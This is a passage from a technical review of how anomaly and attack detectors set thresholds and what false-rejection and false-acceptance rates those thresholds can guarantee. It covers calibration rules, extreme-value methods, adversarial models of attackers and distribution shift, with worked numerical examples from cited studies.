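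An unlucky calibration set affects every later decision, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration scores. This dependence matters for methods that assume independent p-values, such as Fisher's test, which combines a batch's p-values to test whether the batch contains any anomaly. Bates and colleagues calculate that in large samples, when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

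They therefore construct adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, not only on average. With 1,000 calibration scores, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. Larger p-values lead to fewer rejections of both genuine inputs and anomalies.

### How many genuine samples a guarantee needs

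A designer who wants 95% confidence that the FRR of this particular threshold is at most α can choose a higher rank. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, uses a rule that dates back to work by Wilks in 1941 on tolerance limits. A threshold at rank r has an FRR of at most α if at least n − r + 1 calibration scores fall in the top α of the genuine distribution. The number that fall there is binomial, with n trials and probability α, so the designer takes the lowest rank r for which

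probability that Binomial(n, α) ≥ n − r + 1 is at least 95%

For n = 999 and α = 1%, this gives rank 995 instead of 990. The average FRR falls to 0.5%, but the detector misses more attacks in exchange for the extra confidence. In the earlier example, where genuine scores follow N(0,1) and attack scores N(3,1), lowering the FRR from 1% to 0.5% raises the FAR from 25% to about 34%.

The safest available threshold is the highest calibration score. It fails only if all n scores miss the top α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 5%, so

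n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α)

or roughly 3/α for small α. For α = 1% the ratio is 298.1, so the designer needs at least 299 genuine samples. Read in the other direction, 150 samples can certify no FRR below 1 − 0.05^(1/150), which is 1.98%. At 1%, the highest of 150 scores gives only 78% confidence.

| Target FRR | Fewest samples for 95% confidence | Rank to use with 150 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 142 |
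| 5% | 59 | 148 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 (the highest score) |
| 1% | 299 | none is high enough |
| 0.5% | 598 | none is high enough |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | none is high enough |

These are counts of independent samples. Images from the same production batch, or repeated images of the same part, may be so similar that together they carry little more information than one image. In such cases, Deng recommends treating the batch or the part as the unit.

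The unit to count also depends on what the guarantee should cover. Thai and Nguyen ask how much evidence from other products would certify a threshold for a new kind of product. Each kind then counts as one observation, however many images there are, and the same formula requires at least 14 kinds for a target of 20%, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. They had three or four kinds available for certification, and none of their 960 experimental configurations produced a usable threshold. When they counted images instead, for a guarantee that covers only the existing mixture of products, they obtained usable thresholds in 37% to 60% of cases.

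### Measured rates in industrial inspection

Deng tested the 95%-confidence rule on photographs of manufactured parts. The main experiment combined three ways of taking the images with three detectors and three random splits of the data. Each run used 300 genuine images for training, 150 for calibration and another 200 to measure the FRR. For a target FRR of 10%, the rule set the threshold at the 142nd of the 150 calibration scores.

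The mean FRR in the nine combinations of detector and image type ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%. This is close to the expected 6.0%, since a new genuine score exceeds the 142nd lowest of 150 calibration scores with probability 9/151. The expected FRR is set below 10% so that we can be confident the FRR will stay under 10% with a single calibration set.

On a separate dataset of magnetic tiles, with 786 genuine test images per split, two detectors had mean FRRs of 7.3% and 7.5%. One of the six runs had an FRR of 12.3%, above the 10% target. The rule allows the FRR to exceed 10% for about 3% of calibration sets, so if the six runs were independent, the chance of at least one such failure would be 17%.

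Detection was much less stable. One detector, which compares image patches using the pretrained vision network DINOv2, had a mean AUC of 0.974 on one image type and caught 70.7% of the small point defects. Its AUC varied by only about 0.006 across the three splits, but the share of defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The weakest combination caught 8.9%, and its FRR was well under the target. All of these results come from small-scale tests in which the test images came from the same collection as the calibration images.

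### Thresholds that assume a distribution

*FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, describes several other common ways to set a threshold, including adding some multiple of the standard deviation of the training scores to their mean. With a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, the FRR is 0.13% if the scores are normally distributed, but 1.8% if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. For an arbitrary distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the FRR is at most 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%. Training scores also tend to be lower than scores on new genuine samples, so a threshold computed from them can reject more genuine samples than expected. A separate calibration set avoids this bias.

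Another common method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the mean of the genuine samples while allowing for the spread and correlation of the features:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. If genuine inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution with d features, D² follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, so a designer can look up the threshold without calibration scores. The threshold is 23.2 for ten features and a 1% FRR.

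That threshold is correct only if μ and Σ are known exactly. If the designer estimates them from 50 genuine samples, D² averages 9.8 on those samples but 13.2 on fresh genuine inputs. About 8% of the fresh inputs exceed 23.2, even though the data are perfectly normal. The F distribution gives an exact correction for normal data, but real features are rarely normal in the tails, where the threshold lies. Calibrating D² on held-out samples, like any other score, avoids both problems.

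### Extreme-value thresholds

A calibration set of 1,000 scores contains very little information about an event that happens once in 100,000 inputs, but extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) traces the theory's practical use to the North Sea flood of 1953, after which Dutch planners needed to know how high to build dykes against waves higher than any yet seen.

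The method, peaks over threshold, relies on a theorem about the upper tail. For most common distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high starting level u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape γ. A positive shape means a heavy tail, zero an exponential one, and a negative shape a tail with an upper limit. Siffer and colleagues set u at the 98% quantile of the scores and estimate σ and γ from the N scores above it. The threshold for a target FRR of q is then

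t = u + (σ/γ) × [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1]

or u + σ ln(N/(qn)) when γ is zero. The assumptions are that the scores are independent draws from one distribution and that u is high enough for the approximation to hold.

Siffer and colleagues tested the method on streams of 15,000 random values from a normal distribution, for which the correct threshold at q = 0.1% is 3.09. The average error was small and shrank as more values arrived. Starting batches of 300 to 5,000 values all led to the same final accuracy. The researchers also ran the method on recorded network traffic with q = 0.01%, looking for time windows with an unusual share of connection requests. It caught 86% of the attack traffic with less than 4% false alarms. Both percentages count traffic flows, but q applies to time windows, so q is not the share of legitimate traffic that the system will flag.

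The normal distribution has a well-behaved tail, and q = 0.1% needs little extrapolation. Further out, the answer depends heavily on the shape. With 1,000 scores, 20 of them above u, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.2. Changing γ by that amount has the following effect on the threshold:

| Shape γ | Threshold for q = 0.1% | Threshold for q = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | u + 2.3σ | u + 3.9σ |
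| 0 | u + 3.0σ | u + 7.6σ |
| 0.2 | u + 4.1σ | u + 17.9σ |

*Bounded AUKS* (2026) reports that, on two industrial image datasets, the extreme-value threshold became much too high at very low risk levels. It rose above most of the anomaly scores, and the share of anomalies caught fell sharply. The paper still favors extrapolation over raw quantiles in the far tail, where quantiles are unstable because they are based on so few scores.

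Later users have added safeguards. Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, compute scores from an estimated density with known upper and lower bounds. They use these bounds to rule out positive shape parameters, which makes the fit more stable. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) requires at least 30 scores above the 98% quantile, or about 1,500 scores in all, and otherwise uses the ordinary quantile. It describes its 1% setting as a target, not a guaranteed rate. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) compares extreme-value thresholds with plain quantiles at 1% and 0.1%, but not at rates below 1/n, the only rates the calibration rule cannot reach.

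| Method | Assumption about genuine data | Lowest FRR with n calibration scores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration rule | exchangeable scores | 1/(n + 1) | on average over calibration sets |
| Tolerance limit | independent scores from one distribution | about 3/n | 95% confidence for one calibration set |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | normal scores | fixed at 0.13% | none if the scores are not normal |
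| Chi-square cut-off | normal inputs, known mean and covariance | any | none if either assumption fails |
| Peaks over threshold | independent scores, Pareto-like tail | any | approximate |

### How many alarms are real

Even a threshold with a certified FRR may produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of inputs are attacks, Bayes' theorem gives the share of rejections that are attacks:

share of real alarms = π(1 − FAR)/[π(1 − FAR) + (1 − π)FRR]

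This is why 7% of the alarms in the earlier example are attacks and the other 93% are genuine inputs, given one attack in 1,000 inputs, an FRR of 1% and a FAR of 25%. A p-value of 1% therefore does not mean the input has a 1% chance of being genuine.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to a small computer network that logs a million records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only about 67% of the alarms are real at an FRR of 0.001%, and about 2% at an FRR of 0.1%. At an FRR of 0.001%, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%, because that share depends mainly on the FRR. Citing studies of operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson argues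 that people would probably ignore a system in which half of the alarms were false.

Certifying an FRR as low as 0.001% with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent genuine samples. Raising the threshold also reduces detection. In the example with N(0,1) and N(3,1), the threshold must reach about 3.4 before half of the alarms are real. At that threshold, the FRR is 0.034%, which takes about 9,000 samples to certify, and the detector catches only about a third of attacks.

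When inputs arrive in batches, a designer can control the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is at most α on average. They tested a variant on seven datasets in which a tenth of the test inputs were anomalies, with a target of 20%. The average share of false alarms was between 18.7% and 20.2% on five of the datasets, and 9.9% and 2.5% on the other two. The procedure found 98% of the anomalies in one dataset, 68% of the fraudulent payments in another, and none in a third. With the adjusted p-values that hold for 90% of calibration sets, the detection rate on a dataset of handwritten digits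 fell from 42% to 10%.

When attacks are rare, the calibration set must again be large. Suppose a batch of 10,000 inputs contains ten attacks and the designer wants at most 10% of alarms to be false. Even if the detector ranks every attack above every genuine input, the procedure will reject only about 11 inputs, and their p-values must be at most 11 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.011%. Since no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), the calibration set needs about 9,000 genuine samples before the procedure can reject any of these inputs.

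## Can false acceptance be limited without any attack samples?

The calibration rule limits the FRR without any assumption about anomalies, but no rule can do the same for the FAR unless it rejects every input. Let A be the acceptance region and Q the distribution of anomalies, so that the FAR is Q(A), the probability that Q assigns to A. If A contains even one input x, an opponent can submit x every time. Q then puts all its probability on x, and the FAR is 100%. This holds for any threshold and any number of genuine samples.

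A designer who quotes a lower FAR has therefore assumed something about Q. The assumption may be explicit, implicit in the choice of test data, or built into the method. The one-class SVM, for example, uses the origin of the feature space as a stand-in for anomalies.

### Uniform anomalies and the smallest region

The most common assumption is that anomalies fall evenly over some bounded part of the input space. The FAR is then the volume of the acceptance region divided by the volume of that background. For a target FRR of α, the best detector accepts the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of the genuine distribution P. This region is the minimum-volume set studied by Scott and Nowak (2006) in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*:

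G* = the set G with the smallest volume among all sets with P(G) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose genuine inputs follow N(0,1) and anomalies are spread evenly between −10 and 10. A detector that accepts inputs from −1.96 to 1.96 accepts 95% of genuine inputs and 19.6% of anomalies. A detector that accepts everything up to 1.645 also accepts 95% of genuine inputs, but it accepts 58% of anomalies.

If P has a density, the minimum-volume set consists of the inputs whose density exceeds some cut-off, apart from ties at the cut-off. A designer could shrink any other region without changing the FRR by replacing a sparse patch inside it with a denser patch outside it that holds the same share of genuine inputs. Rejecting the least likely inputs is therefore optimal against uniform anomalies.

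Scott and Nowak point out that the minimum-volume set does not depend on how far the uniform background extends. Widening the background in the example to run from −20 to 20 leaves the best interval at −1.96 to 1.96 but lowers its FAR from 19.6% to 9.8%. A designer can therefore use the uniform assumption to choose the region, but the resulting FAR depends on the arbitrary range chosen for the background.

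Finding the region from samples is harder than setting a threshold on an existing score. Scott and Nowak choose the smallest set from a fixed family that holds the required share of the training samples, less a small tolerance. They prove that, with high probability, the chosen set is no larger than the smallest set in the family that truly holds the required share, and that it falls short of that share by at most twice the tolerance. Their general formula for the tolerance is very conservative. For axis-parallel rectangles in the plane, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 760,000 samples. The best achievable error also shrinks slowly in high dimensions, roughly as n^(−1/d) for n samples and d relevant features. Halving it takes about four times as many samples with two features and about a thousand times as many with ten.

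### Turning the problem into classification

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) lets the designer replace the uniform background with any reference distribution μ. An input counts as anomalous if the density of genuine data at that point, relative to μ, is at or below a level ρ, which the designer also chooses.

An ordinary two-class classifier can then find the boundary. The designer draws artificial samples from μ and gives the genuine samples a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the artificial ones ρ/(1 + ρ). At an input with relative density h, the probability that a sample is genuine is h/(h + ρ), which exceeds one half exactly when h exceeds ρ. Designers can also use the classifier's error to compare detectors without labelled anomalies, provided they accept μ as the reference for defining anomalies.

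Steinwart and colleagues applied this to the outgoing network traffic of one computer, recorded over 16 months. They summarised each hour by 12 features scaled between 0 and 1, which gave 11,664 genuine samples, and used a uniform μ over the 12-dimensional cube. Their classifier and a mixture of normal distributions both had much lower errors than a one-class SVM at nearly all levels of ρ. The test contained no intrusions, so it shows which method found smaller regions around normal traffic but not which would catch more attacks.

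Other studies have confirmed that the one-class SVM's region need not be the smallest. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, also trained against artificial points. According to El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, Davenport et al.'s regions were significantly smaller than the one-class SVM's at about the same FRR.

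El-Yaniv and Nisenson lay a grid over the input space, reject everything in cells without a genuine sample, and draw artificial points only from the remaining cells, which avoids sampling a large background. They train a classifier on the genuine and artificial points, then set its threshold at a quantile of its outputs on the genuine ones. They prove that as the sample grows, the result approaches the rule of rejecting the least likely inputs, if the classifier is consistent.

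### How a uniform background makes a detector look better

Suppose that genuine inputs fill a ball and the detector accepts exactly that ball. The designer estimates the FAR by drawing outliers evenly from the smallest cube around it. With more features, the corners take up more of the cube, and the estimate collapses:

| Features | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
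| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% |

Increasing the number of features from two to twenty does not make the detector better at stopping attackers, because it still accepts every input inside the ball.

Tax and Duin knew that most points in a high-dimensional box land in its corners, and proposed drawing artificial outliers evenly from a sphere around the genuine data instead. To do this, draw a vector from a normal distribution, keep its direction and change its length to Ru^(1/d), where R is the radius of the sphere, d is the number of features and u is uniform between 0 and 1. They then chose the kernel width and ν of an SVDD detector by minimising

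λ × (share of support vectors) + (1 − λ) × (share of artificial outliers accepted)

The share of support vectors estimates the FRR, and λ sets the relative weight of the two errors.

They tested the method on images that combined two textures. The detector learned one texture from 400 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and had to reject the other, so real outliers were available for checking the estimate. These are the averages over five runs for one image:

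| Features | Shape of the background | Genuine patches rejected | Artificial outliers accepted | Real outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | sphere | 4.9% | 0.00% | 41.9% |
| 35 | sphere | 3.0% | 1.4% | 40.0% |
| 12 | sphere | 6.5% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 12 | box | 1.6% | 0.01% | 50.7% |

With the box, the estimated FAR was one in 10,000, but the actual FAR was one in two. The sphere also failed at 160 features. Almost none of the 100,000 artificial outliers fell inside the acceptance region, so tightening it could barely lower the estimated FAR, and the search selected a very wide kernel. Tax and Duin judged their method workable up to about 30 features.

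In another of their images, the texture to be rejected consisted of shorter versions of the straws in the genuine texture. The detector accepted 9.9% of the artificial outliers and 98.9% of the real ones. The real outliers were far from uniformly distributed. They formed a tight cluster inside the genuine region, so a better background would not have helped.

### Uniform in which coordinates?

Even the statement that anomalies are uniform depends on how the designer measures the inputs. For example, if a genuine measurement x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, values near 0 are the least likely, so a detector that rejects the least likely values at a 5% FRR rejects everything below 0.224. If the designer records z = x⁴ instead, no information is lost, because each x gives a different z. But the density of z is 1/(2√z), which is highest near 0, so the largest values are now the least likely,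 and a detector with the same FRR rejects every x above 0.975.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) make this argument about density models in general in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A reversible change of coordinates can change which inputs have low density, so even an exact model of the genuine density does not determine which inputs are anomalies. The reference distribution μ of Steinwart and colleagues removes this ambiguity, because a density relative to μ stays the same when the designer transforms μ along with the data. But the designer still has to choose μ without guidance from genuine samples.

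### A game against an opponent who must keep a distance

El-Yaniv and Nisenson replace the fixed background with an opponent who chooses Q. They assume that the learner knows P exactly. The learner moves first and chooses a rejection probability r(x) for every input x, keeping the average over genuine inputs at or below α. The opponent, who knows P and r, then chooses Q from a set of allowed distributions to minimize the average rejection probability under Q. The FAR is 1 minus that average.

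If attacks can follow any distribution, a rule that always makes the same decision on a given input has a worst-case FAR of 100%, by the argument at the start of this section. Rejecting every input at random with probability α lowers this to 1 − α. No rule with an FRR of α can guarantee a lower FAR, because its smallest rejection probability on any input cannot exceed α, its average over genuine inputs. At an FRR of 5%, the best guarantee is a FAR of 95%, which El-Yaniv and Nisenson call practically worthless.

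When the opponent's choice of Q is restricted, rejecting the inputs least likely under the genuine data is the best deterministic rule only if the opponent still has enough freedom. For any allowed Q that gives a likely input more probability than an unlikely one, another allowed distribution must favour the unlikely input by at least as much and match Q on all other inputs. The opponent must also be able to swap the probabilities of two equally likely inputs. A uniform anomaly distribution meets both conditions.

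Rejecting the least likely genuine inputs may not be the best strategy against an opponent who imitates common behaviour. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with three possible inputs, whose genuine probabilities are 6%, 9% and 85%, and an FRR limit of 10%. The learner can reject either the first or the second, but not both. If the opponent always uses probabilities of 1%, 2% and 97%, rejecting the 6% input catches 1% of attacks and rejecting the 9% input catches 2%, so the learner should reject the 9% input. In the extreme case, an intruder who has watched a legitimate user always submits that user's most common input, and a detector that rejects the least likely inputs accepts every attempt.

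The more useful version of the game requires Q to differ from P by a set amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ)

D(Q‖P) is large when Q often produces inputs that are rare under P. Requiring a minimum value of the reverse divergence, D(P‖Q), would not restrain the opponent, who could meet it by almost never using one particular input and would hardly have to change the attack.

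Suppose that one common input has probability 90%, ten rare inputs have 1% each, and the FRR limit is 5%. A deterministic rule can reject five of the rare inputs, and the opponent then submits one of the other five every time. This attack has a divergence of log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, the largest possible here, and its FAR is 100%. A randomised rule can reject each of the ten rare inputs half the time, for the same FRR of 5%. The opponent's best response is to mix one rare input with the common one, using as little of the rare input as the required divergence allows:

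| Required divergence | Share of attacks using the rare input | FAR, deterministic rule | FAR, randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 26% | 100% | 87% |
| 5 bits | 84% | 100% | 58% |
| 6.6 bits | 100% | 100% | 50% |

El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that this pattern is general. Unless the opponent can do as well as in the unrestricted game, the best attack uses at most two inputs, so the learner can find the best randomised rule by solving a linear programme. In their simulations, with 50 possible inputs and an FRR of 5%, both kinds of rule were ineffective when the required divergence was small. The randomised rule did significantly better at larger divergences, but the advantage disappeared when the divergence was very large. Randomising does not always help. With sixteen inputs of probability 5%, one of 20% and a required divergence of 3 bits, the linear programme returned a rule that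 rejects every input at the same rate, for every FRR limit they tried.

The game also allows only one attempt. If the detector makes a fresh random choice each time, an opponent with a 50% chance per attempt has a 94% chance of getting in at least once in four attempts. A system that randomises would have to limit retries or give the same answer to the same input.

The harder problem is that the learner must be given the required divergence, which cannot be estimated from genuine samples. For biometrics, El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest measuring it by comparing each person with the rest of the population. That would give the divergence for zero-effort impostors, but someone imitating the person could come closer.

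### Calibrating on known generators

El-Yaniv and Nisenson also consider fixing the highest tolerable FAR and then minimising the FRR. They show that, under mild conditions, the same rules are optimal for both problems. If samples of the anomalies are available, a designer can cap the FAR with the calibration rule by swapping the two classes. This is possible for fakes made by published generators, because the designer can produce as many as necessary.

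*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that either certifies an image as real or abstains. The detector runs a known image generator backwards to find an input that would produce the image, regenerates the image from that input, and measures how closely the result matches the original. Generated images tend to match more closely than real ones, so the detector uses the closeness of the match as its anomaly score. It repeats this for every generator on its list and certifies the image only if none of them reproduces it well.

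For each generator, Hashmi and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector certifies at most 1% of that generator's own images. An image must pass every generator's threshold, including that of the one that made it, so the bound also covers any mixture of the listed generators. Certifying a FAR of 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent samples per generator, by the same formula as for the FRR. Hashmi and colleagues calibrated on only 200 images from each of five generators, but a designer can easily generate more.

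Keeping the FAR low in this way can mean rejecting most genuine inputs. Hashmi and colleagues used one generator to score 3,000 images from Reddit, then applied thresholds calibrated for several generators. The threshold for a generator from 2022 left 1,116 images (37%) certifiable, while the thresholds for four newer configurations left between 55 and 79 (at most 2.6%). These figures are not FRRs, because nobody had verified which images were real, but they show how few images may be certifiable. Conventional detectors fared worse at the same FAR. The most accurate of the twenty tested classified 93% of images correctly at its default threshold, but it could certify almost no real images when the researchers limited its FAR to 1%.

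The bound covers only the listed generators, and Hashmi and colleagues state that it excludes private and unknown ones and that a certificate is not proof of origin. The procedure also needs attack samples, because it uses fakes to set the threshold. Fakes from different generators can differ greatly in how hard they are to detect, as they did for the speech detector of Niekurzak and colleagues. A FAR bound from the easiest of their speech-synthesis systems would not have predicted the FAR for the hardest.

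### Why more genuine samples do not help

With enough genuine samples, a designer can learn P as precisely as necessary, but those samples alone still don't determine the best detector. Suppose genuine inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while anomalies are spread evenly over either the lower half or the upper half of that range. A designer who knew which half contained the anomalies could reject it, for an FRR of 50%, a FAR of 0% and an average error of 25%.

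A designer who has only genuine samples sees the same data in both worlds, so must use the same rule in both. Suppose it rejects a share a of the lower half and a share b of the upper half. The FRR is (a + b)/2, and the FAR is 1 − a in one world and 1 − b in the other. Averaged over the two worlds, the FAR is 1 − (a + b)/2, so it and the FRR always sum to 100%. The mean of FRR and FAR is therefore at least 50% in one of the worlds, twice what an informed designer could achieve, and more genuine samples cannot reduce this bound.

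Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove general results of this kind in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They ask whether any algorithm trained only on genuine data can approach the best detector in a given family, whatever the anomalies are. If genuine inputs and anomalies may overlap, as in the example, no algorithm can, except in trivial cases. Ruling out overlap is not enough by itself, but learning is possible if the number of possible inputs is also finite and the family contains nearly every possible rule. A detector can then accept the inputs it has seen and reject the rest, and with enough samples it will have seen almost all the genuine ones. Digital images are finite in number, but even a 16 by 16 image in pure black and white has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so no training set could come close to covering them.

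## Why does a fixed threshold stop holding when genuine inputs change?

The calibration rule controls the false rejection rate (FRR) only while new genuine inputs are exchangeable with the calibration samples. When genuine inputs shift, the acceptance region stays the same, so the share of them that falls outside it can change. There are two ways to bound how much that share can grow.

### How far the false rejection rate can move

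Let P be the distribution of genuine inputs during calibration, P′ their distribution in deployment, and R the set of inputs the detector rejects. The false rejection rate (FRR) is P(R) during calibration and P′(R) in deployment.

The total variation distance between P and P′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same region:

TV(P, P′) = maximum over all regions A of |P′(A) − P(A)|

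It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. Since R is one of the regions in the maximum,

new FRR ≤ old FRR + TV(P, P′)

This is the additive bound. The multiplicative bound uses ratios instead of differences. Suppose that no region has become more than B times as likely as it was, so that P′(A) ≤ B × P(A) for every region A. Setting A = R gives

new FRR ≤ B × old FRR

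With B = 5, an FRR of 1% can rise to at most 5%. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) credits this inequality to Park and colleagues. Both bounds start from the threshold's true FRR, which an unlucky calibration set can leave above the target. If the true FRR is 1.4% instead of 1%, it can rise to 7% with B = 5.

The table applies the bounds to four changes, each starting from an FRR of 1%. The last column gives the exact result for the normal scores and the worst case for the other three.

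| Change in genuine inputs | Total variation | B | Additive bound | Multiplicative bound | New FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores move from N(0,1) to N(1,1) | 38% | unlimited | 39% | none | 9.2% |
| Five equally common, non-overlapping conditions reduce to one | 80% | 5 | 81% | 5% | 5% |
| A rare subgroup grows from 0.05% to about 1% | 1% | 21 | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| A kind of input never seen before makes up 5% | 5% | unlimited | 6% | none | 5.95% |

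In the second row, each condition supplied a fifth of the calibration data. In the worst case, every rejected calibration input came from the one condition that remains, so the 1% of all the data that was rejected is 5% of that condition's data. The subgroup in the third row is Pournaderi's example. The multiplicative bound is very pessimistic there because it treats all inputs as if they had become 21 times as likely, although the change affects only 1% of them.

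A designer who can choose a plausible B in advance can add a margin by calibrating at α/B. For B = 5 and a 1% target, that means calibrating at 0.2%. Certifying this rate with 95% confidence takes at least 1,497 genuine samples instead of 299, and in the running example, with attack scores from N(3,1), the FAR rises from 25% to 45%. Pournaderi notes that the resulting error rate is typically far below the target, so much of the margin is usually unnecessary.

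The additive bound is tighter if it uses the distance between score distributions instead of raw input distributions. If a factory repaints its floor, every new photograph may differ from every calibration photograph, which makes the total variation distance between the image distributions 1. But if the score does not depend on the floor, the FRR does not change.

A single threshold rejects only the upper tail of the scores, so differences elsewhere don't matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, compares only tails and never exceeds the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) uses distances of this kind to bound the error of thresholds taken from ranked samples. If genuine scores keep a mean of 0 but their standard deviation doubles, the total variation distance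 is 32% and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 16%. Using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance therefore lowers the bound on the FRR from 33% to 17%, compared with an actual FRR of 12%.

The system itself may cause the change. For example, people rejected by a voice check might begin to speak more carefully. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies the additive bound to settings where the data depend on the predictor in use.

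A designer who has only old genuine samples can compute neither distance nor B, because they depend on inputs that have not arrived. More calibration samples reduce the threshold's sampling error but do not narrow the gap between the distributions. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction "debatable" because the correction vanishes only if the distributions move closer together as the sample grows.

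### The coverage gap

The additive bound assumes that the calibration samples all came from one distribution, but genuine inputs may already have been changing while the designer collected them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that covers this case and allows the samples to depend on each other. They work with coverage, which for a detector is the share of genuine inputs it accepts. The coverage gap is how far coverage falls below the target 1 − α, which equals how far the FRR exceeds α.

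Their proof compares the new input with each calibration sample in turn. Put the n calibration scores and the new score in one list, with the new score last. In any such list, at most a share α of the scores lie above the cut-off that the calibration rule applies, so a randomly chosen position is above it with probability at most α. The new score is always in the last position, however, not a random one. Swapping it with the score in position i changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance between the lists before and after the swap. Averaging over the positions gives

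coverage gap ≤ (1/(n + 1)) × Σᵢ TV(list, list with positions i and n + 1 swapped)

If the scores are exchangeable, every distance in the sum is zero and the original guarantee returns.

For independent samples, each term is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between calibration sample i and the new input. When all the calibration samples share one distribution, the resulting bound is weaker than the additive bound. For normal scores that rise by 1, it allows a gap of 62 percentage points instead of 38. It is more useful when the calibration samples come from different distributions. If genuine inputs changed abruptly during collection and have been stable since, only the samples from before the change add to the bound. With 100 such samples among 999, the gap is at most ten points, however large the change was.

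Barber and colleagues also prove a multiplicative bound, because adding even a small distance to a very low target can make the error rate many times higher. If a share 1 − ε of the calibration distribution matches deployment and the rest is arbitrary, the FRR is at most α/(1 − ε). This is the multiplicative bound with B = 1/(1 − ε), so B = 5 when only a fifth of the calibration distribution matches deployment.

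They measured the gap on prediction intervals that should miss 10% of outcomes. One test used 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. The standard method missed 14.8% of outcomes, even though it added each new record to its data before predicting the next. When they shuffled the same records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, it missed 10.1%. The extra misses came from a long stretch in the middle of the period when the transfers were noisier. If the transfers had become steadier instead, the method would have missed too few outcomes, and the bound does not show in advance which kind of error will occur.

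Differences between places can have the same effect as changes over time. In another test, Barber and colleagues used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone of the United States to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 counties elsewhere. The standard intervals failed to contain the actual change in 25.7% of those counties. They conclude that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if new inputs bear no resemblance to the old ones.

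### A misplaced threshold or a damaged ranking

A rise in the FRR can have two causes that look the same in genuine data. Suppose background noise raises every score by 1 in the running example, where the threshold is 2.326. The fixed threshold now rejects 9.2% of genuine inputs and accepts 4.7% of attacks. Raising the threshold by 1 restores the original rates of 1% and 25%.

Now suppose only the genuine scores rise. The frozen threshold again rejects 9.2% of genuine inputs and still accepts 25% of attacks. Raising the threshold by 1 brings the FRR back to 1% but increases the FAR to 63%, because the genuine scores are now closer to the attack scores.

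| Change in scores | FRR, frozen | FAR, frozen | FAR after resetting FRR to 1% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 25% | 98% |
| Genuine and attack scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 4.7% | 25% | 98% |
| Only genuine scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 25% | 63% | 92% |
| Genuine and attack scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 63% | 25% | 98% |
| Standard deviation of genuine scores doubles | 12% | 25% | 95% | 91% |

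When genuine and attack scores shift together, the detector still ranks inputs as well as before, so resetting the threshold fully fixes the problem. When the genuine scores move towards the attack scores, the detector ranks inputs less well. A new threshold can then restore one error rate only by raising the other, and fixing both requires a better score.

Someone who monitors only genuine inputs sees the same scores in the second and third rows. They can restore the FRR in both cases, but they cannot know whether this will return the FAR to 25% or raise it to 63%. To find out, they need labelled anomalies from the new condition. The DCASE baseline whose AUC fell below 50% on normal clips from a new operating condition had a damaged ranking, which changing the threshold could not have repaired.

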